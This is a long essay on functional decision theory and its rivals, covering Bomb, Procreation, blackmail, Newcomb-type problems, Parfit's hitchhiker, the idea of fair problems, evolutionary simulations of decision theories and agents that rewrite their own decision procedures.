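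Schwarz states the two assumptions the case depends on. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so an FDT agent might really receive the threat. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing can't deter anyone in future. A reader objected that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. That is right. If the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if refusers face the threat less than a millionth as often as payers. Schwarz answered that he needs only one possible blackmailer who is that reliable.

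He admits that this is a weak objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He intends his next case, Procreation, to show that FDT agents can also do worse by a more neutral measure.

A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that it would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have been born. Put a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and never existing at 0, and let w be the probability that his father's choice followed what FDT recommends. The man compares

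Have children: 60

Don't: (1 − w) × 100

So under FDT, if w is above 40%, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father doesn't have children and is happy.

A reader's example, which Schwarz restates in his comments, has the same structure with less at stake. Fred walks Alice's dog, and on Monday she pays him the agreed $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she was reading about FDT on Monday and worked out that it would recommend returning the $9. This amused her so much that she paid him in full. If FDT had recommended refusing, she would have given him only $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place compares the $11 he keeps by returning the $9 with the $10 he would have had if FDT recommended refusing, so he returns the $9, even though he already has the $20 and could keep all of it.

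Unlike Bomb, these two cases require the assumption that the father and Alice respond to what FDT recommends, whether or not the man or Fred follows it. A CDT agent therefore receives the same benefit without having to give anything up. Schwarz argues that an FDT agent supposes that FDT's recommendations in general are different, not just that she herself is disposed to act differently, so she can make a sacrifice for a benefit that others get without one.

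One reader replies that Procreation compares agents who face different problems, because the son's choice is tied to his father's only if the son follows FDT. If we suppose that fathers always share their sons' theory, then CDT fathers tend not to have children, and few happy CDT sons exist. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't affect Schwarz's original case, in which the father follows FDT whatever the son does. A defender of FDT can still say that the son should not benefit from a rule he would break himself, but this sounds more like a moral objection than a claim about what is best for him.

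### Can she make an exception for this case?

The agent in front of the bomb might wish to be someone who takes Left in general but not now. The same wish appears in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent never envies another person merely for her choice, and imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who envies the one-boxer Irene. Chappell answers in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She wishes she had had Irene's disposition, so that the predictor filled the box, and had still taken both boxes.

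A defender of FDT replies, as with blackmail and retaliation, that a good predictor will foresee any exception an agent makes to her policy. In Bomb, the agent can't make an exception for the case she observes, because the predictor examined only how she would respond to seeing a bomb.

This shows that Rachel's wish is almost never granted. But the agent with the bomb already has the worse outcome of the prediction and wants only to survive it. If she takes Right, the prediction was correct and she loses $100, like everyone else with her policy.

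### A bet that has lost

Demski gives another answer in his comments on the article. An agent who takes Left avoids the bomb with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. He compares objecting to the rare case where she doesn't to a gambler calling a bet irrational because he has just lost it. He also thinks that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do across that whole process. In Bomb, the error rate provides such an account. If there were no predictor and the agent simply had to choose between burning for certain and paying $100, FDT would recommend paying.

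The comparison with the gambler is incomplete. Once the dice have fallen, he has nothing left to decide and can only complain about a past choice, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk away without paying. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, that gambler faces the question of whether he has any reason to pay apart from honesty.

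MacAskill has a separate objection to judging choices by a prior. Someone may at first think she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then taste both and find that she prefers hummus. He argues that avocado is the better choice by her prior, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like is better even by her prior. He is right about the sandwiches, for the same reason that an updateless agent can learn from an urn. But in Bomb, the best policy by the prior is to take the bomb when the agent sees it, so his reply doesn't make that choice more acceptable.

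### Guaranteed Payoffs and the driver

Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay the driver, at least if the dollar amounts already account for her gratitude and conscience. For many critics this is the most awkward reply, because anyone who thinks she should pay has to reject or limit the principle, and then can't use it unchanged against FDT in Bomb.

MacAskill is consistent about this, since under his global CDT it is rational to be someone who pays but not to pay. But people who would pay the driver and would not burn need a principle that separates the two cases. Gauthier's later condition does this by allowing an agent to carry out a commitment at a loss only if she ends up better off than if she had never made it. The table applies this condition to the cases above, assuming very reliable predictors.

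| | Guaranteed Payoffs | Gauthier's later condition | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the city after the rescue | keep the $1,000 | pay | pay |
| Two transparent boxes, both full | take both | take one | take one |
| Blackmailer asks for $1 | pay | pay | refuse |
| Bomb in Left | Right | Right | Left |

Gauthier's column probably matches more people's judgements than the other two, but a predictor will foresee its exceptions too. An agent who follows it will usually find a bomb in Left and pay only $100, but she also loses the deterrence she would have gained by refusing blackmail. Parfit also asks why a past benefit should give anyone a reason to act now. He grants that the idea has some appeal for promises, but finds little sense in it for threats.

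### Binding oneself without approving of the act

The causal decision theorist can explain why the policies look attractive without accepting any of FDT's verdicts on acts. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class followed EDT. Many argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the million is there, and agreed that this reasoning also supports taking one box when both are transparent.

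Schwarz agrees that someone who hears of the problem early enough should commit herself to taking one box, but he understands this as turning her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deliberating. She may then take one box, and may have been rational to arrange this, but on his view she never rationally decides to do so. MacAskill makes a similar distinction. He rejects the label "rational irrationality" because the disposition is rational and the act is not, so no single thing is both.

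Schwarz also suggests changing what the agent wants. A blackmail victim with enough pride would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit, so CDT recommends that he refuse. This change resembles MacIntosh's proposal for retaliation and gives the victim most of the protection that FDT is meant to provide against human blackmailers.

The proposal mentioned earlier, to treat FDT as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, builds on this common ground. On this reading, FDT is a theory of commitment and not a rival to CDT and EDT. A person resolves once to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to, even in situations she has never thought of. She doesn't have to believe that the resulting acts are rational. In front of the bomb, she can choose Left from loyalty to her earlier resolution, even if she thinks it is a terrible mistake by the standards of decision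 theory. People do something similar when they resolve in the evening to get up early, and then get up although they no longer want to.

CDT supports this resolution only in part, because making it can't influence a predictor who finished the simulation before she thought of it. Supporters of the proposal answer that hardly anyone has faced such a detailed forecast before resolving to act this way, so this exception rarely matters in practice.

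A more serious question is whether the agent should keep her resolution if she reconsiders it. If it truly binds her, she is Schwarz's automaton and makes no choice. If it does not, she needs a reason to keep it, and loyalty might be one. But if loyalty matters more to her than her life, her payoffs are no longer those of Bomb, and CDT recommends Left too. If it matters less, the critics will tell her to break the resolution.

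### What seeing the bomb changes

If the boxes are closed and there is no note, most of the disagreement disappears. Suppose burning is bad, but nowhere near as bad as losing $10²⁶. EDT and FDT both recommend Left, because an agent who takes Left is almost certain to find it empty. CDT can recommend it as well. If she is confident that she will take Left, she thinks a bomb is extremely unlikely, and paying $100 to avoid it looks wasteful. (If she is confident that she will take Right, she expects a bomb in Left and has good reason to pay. Under CDT, either expectation supports the choice it predicts.)

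Once she sees the bomb, an agent who follows CDT or EDT assigns it probability 1 and takes Right. An FDT agent still compares the two possible outputs of her decision procedure as she would have before she looked. The dispute is over whether possibilities that an agent's evidence has ruled out should still count, at their earlier weight, when what happens in them depends on how she would act here. It is not about the arithmetic, or even mainly about the difference between causal and logical dependence. Demski notes that the case for Left needs no unusual counterfactuals, because Left is the best strategy for the whole game as judged from the start.

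Some defenders try to support the premise by arguing that an agent who receives a threat can't be sure she isn't just a figure in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz replies that he is certain he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The doubt has some basis if the predictor runs a detailed simulation that might be conscious, but very little if the predictor is a driver who judges by looking at someone's face.

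Someone who rejects the premise can still accept the updating version of FDT. An agent who follows that version takes one box when it is closed, but she keeps the $1,000 instead of paying the driver, pays the blackmailer and does not retaliate after an attack.

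## Do agents who follow these theories end up better off?

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually end up with far more money than two-boxers. In Parfit's hitchhiker, people who would pay the driver are much more likely to survive than those who wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares base most of their case for FDT on results like these, and call this the argument from utility. They imagine a parent who is glad to hear that her daughter follows FDT, because the daughter will get more of what she wants. They would find it strange if the parent had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality in case her daughter adopted it and did worse.

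In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky proposes finding out which agents leave with the most money and working out from them what is reasonable, instead of first deciding what is reasonable and then checking whether reasonable agents get rich. He also describes a version in which a life is at stake. Your daughter has a disease that kills 90% of patients. Box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would still insist on the "reasonable" choice of taking both boxes.

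In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell objects to judging a decision theory by whether its followers end up better off. If someone rewarded you for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument, you would be better off believing it, but the argument would still be fallacious.

### Choices and opportunities

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives the classic reply for two-boxers. Lewis argues that they never had a choice about having a million, because no million was there when they chose. The reason they are not rich is that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had reached the same conclusion in 1978, and James Joyce defended it in 1999.

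Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops the reply with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the person choosing has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and nearly always gets the million, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue becomes far richer even though he passes up $1,000 every month, and his eye color explains his wealth better than his choices do. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on a brain scan. One-boxers tend to have the neural property the predictor looks for, so the opaque box is usually full when they choose.

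Wealth can still be evidence of good choices. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and people can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups are equally likely to get the cheque, so only their choices can explain the difference.

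The two sides disagree about what counts as an opportunity. Wells treats whatever the agent's act cannot causally influence as part of her circumstances, so what is in box B is a matter of luck. An FDT agent thinks that its contents depend on what her procedure returns, so for her everyone had the same opportunity, which was to take one box predictably. As with dominance, each side's standard assumes its own theory. (If the neural property has nothing to do with how she reasons, FDT agrees with Wells and recommends both boxes.)

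EDT agents are less able than FDT agents to cite their winnings as evidence that they chose rationally. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe objects that it is unfair to compare her with a one-boxer who had more money in front of her. When this objection fails, she brings up an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. An EDT agent takes both boxes in that game and usually finds one empty, so by that argument the EDT agent chose irrationally. An FDT agent takes one box in both games and can use the argument consistently.

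Wells also describes a game in which EDT agents end up poorer although everyone has the same opportunities by his causal standard. The box again holds the cheque or the bill, and the agent can again take it for free or pay $3,000. This time, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay. He turns on a light if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He leaves the light off if the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide about the light. She can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If he predicts perfectly, EDT values her options like this once she has looked:

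| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If she looked, an EDT agent would pay for the box whatever the light showed, because paying is evidence that the box holds the cheque. She would lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free without looking, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. An FDT agent does the same, since the output of her decision procedure could not change how the coin landed.

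### Does Newcomb's predictor treat people fairly?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a problem can reward agents for following a bad theory. If a predictor gave money only to agents who always pick the alphabetically first option, that would be no reason to choose alphabetically. They deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because its predictor responds only to the choice it predicts, however the agent reaches it. A follower of any theory can therefore get the million by predictably taking one box. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival theory.

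Lewis proves, with regret, that a predictor cannot impoverish EDT agents for following EDT if they know the rules. Two-boxers would have liked the opposite result, because they want to show that a predictor can impoverish rational people whichever theory of rationality is correct. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave $1 million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence of getting the million, so EDT recommends it. If EDT condemns two-boxing, it recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If it condemns neither, nobody gets the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT condemns one-boxing. All three cases are contradictory, so the predictor cannot do what he announced. Lewis therefore calls the dispute a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its view of what the one-boxers' wealth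 is evidence for.

FDT agents don't have this protection. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win. They consider the game unfair to the FDT agent, but it seems to meet their own condition for fairness, because everyone who performs the same act gets the same result.

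The difficulty is clearer in a version of Newcomb's problem. An infallible predictor gives the same problem to a copy of the FDT agent, and puts $1,000,000 in box B for anyone he expects to choose differently from the copy. The FDT agent and her copy follow the same procedure, so they make the same choice and her box B is empty. She gets nothing if she takes only box B and $1,000 if she takes both boxes, so she takes both. An EDT agent can work out that the copy takes both, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000.

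Since the copy takes both boxes, the million goes to exactly the people the predictor expects to take one box. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares call fair. So if fairness depends only on the payoff of each act, the two problems must be equally fair.

A formal definition would have to take into account why each act has the payoff it does. In Newcomb's problem, each player's payoffs depend on what her own decision procedure returns, whereas in the game with the copy, everyone's payoffs depend on what FDT returns. But stating this difference requires saying what the payoffs would be if FDT returned something else, and the theory already has trouble with counterpossibles of this kind.

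The definition of a fair problem also can't exclude every problem with copies, because that would exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing an FDT agent who has to act differently from an FDT copy with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a CDT copy. In the version with boxes, each agent then gets $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to translate problems this way in general, or whether every problem can be translated. Until someone does, "fair" remains undefined, and "FDT wins every fair problem" is a promising conjecture.

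### Two games that make one-boxers poor

Schwarz proposed Newcomb's Revenge in 2022. An agent sees the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. A demon has tried to find out what she would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. It left the opaque box empty if it concluded that she would take one box there, and put $1,000,000 in it if it concluded that she would take both. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so if the demon is right, agents who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

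This case doesn't meet the condition for a fair problem, because whether the agent gets the million depends on what they would do in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned a mind reader who rewards two-boxers in this way and set the case aside. Schwarz can't see why it is any less fair than Newcomb's original problem, where the demon favours people disposed to one-box. I think the cases differ, because in the original the disposition concerns the choice the agent is about to make. But this difference only excuses an FDT agent's loss, and someone choosing a disposition for life still has to consider both demons.

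Suppose she will meet one of them, that both are infallible, and that she meets the original with probability h. Her expected winnings are

Would one-box in the original: h × $1,000,000 + (1 − h) × $1,000

Would two-box in the original: h × $1,000 + (1 − h) × $1,001,000

One-boxing is the better policy only if h is above about 50.03%. A strictly updateless agent who starts out thinking the two games equally likely should therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even when she knows she is facing it. Schwarz assumes that FDT agents one-box, but whether they do depends on their prior, as it did when an updateless agent had to consider No-mega as well as Omega.

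A reader of Schwarz's post argues that the original problem is much more common, because people often judge others' character when deciding whether to trust them, whereas hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy elsewhere. Schwarz answers that Newcomb-like problems may be common only if people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison, since other concerns, such as the hitchhiker's gratitude, change the payoffs.

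His earlier case, *Poor one-boxers* (2012), concerns someone who cares only about how much she can spend today. Every morning she receives a pension of $1,000 if she took both boxes the day before, and $100 if she took only one. A psychologist then studies her brain and offers her two boxes. The transparent one holds $10. The opaque one holds $100 if he expects her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. His predictions are right about 99% of the time.

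By the time she chooses, she already has today's pension, and she doesn't care about tomorrow's. EDT therefore recommends one box and CDT recommends both. An EDT agent usually has $200 to spend each day and occasionally $100, while a CDT agent usually has $1,010 and occasionally $1,110. The two-boxers could ask the one-boxers why they aren't rich. Schwarz considers this unfair, because the two-boxers weren't trying to get the next day's pension, but he thinks one-boxers are just as unfair when they mock two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

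Lewis had conjectured that nobody could construct a reversed problem of this kind, and Schwarz says only that his story comes close. The story avoids Lewis's proof because agents receive most of the money before they choose. The EDT agent already knows which pension she has, so her choice is no evidence about it.

The case doesn't count against FDT. Yesterday's choice came from the same procedure as today's, and an FDT agent doesn't treat the pension she already has as settled when she compares the procedure's possible outputs. She usually has $1,010 if it returns "both boxes" and $200 if it returns "one box", so she takes both and does as well as the CDT agent. The pension rewards yesterday's act rather than a theory. The case fails the fairness condition if each day is a separate problem, but meets it if the whole series is one problem, and then EDT is the theory that loses.

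### What "does best" compares

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of success without distinguishing them. These include how agents compare with one another, the average result over repeated problems, and results in worlds other than the agent's own. He separates a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, for example, the standard of success is checkmate, but players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. He argues that CDT and EDT are meant as standards for judging acts, whereas most of the claims about FDT's success concern which procedure is best to follow, in which case FDT isn't really their rival.

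The figures below use 99% accuracy throughout.

| Comparison | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Two acts, with the forecast held fixed | two-boxing better by $1,000 | not paying better by $1,000 |
| Two policies, before the forecast | one-boxing better by $979,000 | paying better by $979,010 |
| Two procedures, over a whole life | depends on which problems she meets | depends on which problems she meets |

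The argument from utility needs the disputed premise that the second row determines which act is rational.

MacAskill also thinks the answer about the daughter depends on what the parent knows. A parent who could see into box B would hope that her daughter, who couldn't, followed CDT and took both boxes. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, a parent would hope that her daughter followed any other theory. A real person would probably do best by following some other procedure, since nobody could do these theories' calculations at every moment.

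Demski replies in the comments that expected utility by the agent's own prior is a perfectly clear measure, and that UDT gets the most of it, at least in single-player games with no uncertainty about logic. That is true, but it follows from the fact that UDT chooses by that measure. CDT agents likewise do best by the measure they use, which is causal expected utility at the moment of choice.

### An evolutionary test

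One way to avoid arguing about standards is to let agents who follow different theories compete and see how many of each survive. Topper built a simulation in which agents who earn more leave more copies of themselves. His first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, Cooperators and Defectors. Cooperators always cooperate, and Defectors represent CDT agents.

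Each player sees a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal reads "FDT" and otherwise defect. In the first generation, an FDT agent expects 6.8 per game, a Defector 6.1 and a Cooperator 3.1. After 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the population, favouring high earners, removes 1%, favouring low earners, and changes 0.1% to a random type. FDT agents eventually dominate.

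FDT agents do better only if the signal is accurate enough. At an accuracy of 60% or less, they never cooperate, so they behave like Defectors and spread at the same rate. At about 65%, they begin to win. The payoffs roughly explain why. With three equal groups and a signal with accuracy p, an FDT agent who sees "FDT" gains 6p² − 3 by cooperating, which is positive only when p is above about 71%. Once the Cooperators have died out and the population is half FDT and half CDT, the threshold falls to about 64%.

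FDT agents also benefit from their theory only when enough other agents follow it. When Topper started with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent, FDT still won in the end, but he reports that the FDT agents began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they gained nothing from their theory, so mutation, which changes agents' types at random, must have raised their numbers to that point. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

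This game is a poor test of the claim about fair problems, because the signal identifies a player's type and not what she will do. Cooperators always cooperate, yet FDT agents exploit them. An agent who cooperated with anyone who seemed to be of her own type would earn as much here as an FDT agent, without reasoning about decision procedures.

Topper's second game, the transparent Newcomb problem, doesn't have this fault, because the predictor forecasts the act. Box B is worth 10,000, box A is worth 1,000 and the predictor is 99% accurate. An FDT agent expects 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT takes over within 100 generations, and starting with nothing but CDT agents makes no difference to the population 200 generations later. More generally, FDT agents do better if the larger prize exceeds the smaller by a factor of more than

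p / (2p − 1)

where p is the predictor's accuracy. At 99% the larger prize need only be about 1% bigger, but at 60% it must be more than three times as big. Topper also ran the game six times with random prizes and accuracies above 50%. FDT quickly dominated in three of the runs, and the lowest accuracy among those was 68.9%.

In a third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right on average, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But the program makes CDT agents ignore one another's guesses, which Topper admits is rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to predict what other CDT agents will guess, even if she can't influence them.

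Causal decision theorists can accept the result of the transparent Newcomb simulation. The simulation rewards policies over many generations, so it confirms the second row of the table above, which they never denied. The accuracies are of practical interest because people who can read one another only slightly better than chance gain from FDT only when the benefit of being trusted is several times what they give up by being trustworthy.

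### Rewriting oneself

An agent who can rewrite her own program can change how she makes decisions without waiting for evolution. Yudkowsky came to Newcomb's problem by thinking about AI systems that can do this, and in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* he describes such rewriting as an easy way to precommit.

A CDT agent who rewrites her own program still doesn't become an FDT agent. Suppose one reliable predictor scans her on Sunday, she rewrites herself on Monday, and another reliable predictor scans her on Tuesday. As with the contract to one-box, she commits to one-boxing only where she can still influence the prediction. Her new program therefore checks the date of each scan, and takes one box from Tuesday's predictor and both boxes from Sunday's. If Sunday's predictor foresaw this, she will usually find his opaque box empty. An FDT agent takes one box from each predictor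 and sees no reason to rewrite herself.

She also needs to know which problems to prepare for. If she expects Newcomb's Revenge as often as the original problem, then under CDT she should not commit to one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it counts in FDT's favour that, as far as they know, its followers don't want to replace it in fair problems. They have to limit the claim to fair problems because an FDT agent who learned that someone was about to kill every follower of FDT would have good reason to adopt another theory. It would be odd to conclude from this that FDT is mistaken, so a causal decision theorist can ask why CDT should be judged mistaken when its followers want to replace it. A CDT agent rewrites herself because doing so has good effects, which is the reason CDT gives for any act. The date of the scan isn't arbitrary for her either, since it determines whether she can still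 influence the prediction.

The defender answers that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the killer, responds only to choices. CDT's followers want to abandon the theory because of what it tells them to do, not because somebody dislikes it. This difference is real, but it depends on a notion of fairness that nobody has made precise.

I think CDT's advice to self-modify is not much of an objection to it if the theory is only supposed to say which act is best at a given moment. The objection is stronger if CDT is supposed to say which procedure an agent should keep or a designer should build, because it then recommends a procedure other than itself. Even so, a designer who starts before any relevant scan, and who expects the original problem more often than its reverse, would build a one-boxer under either theory. The two theories would give her different advice only about predictions already made.
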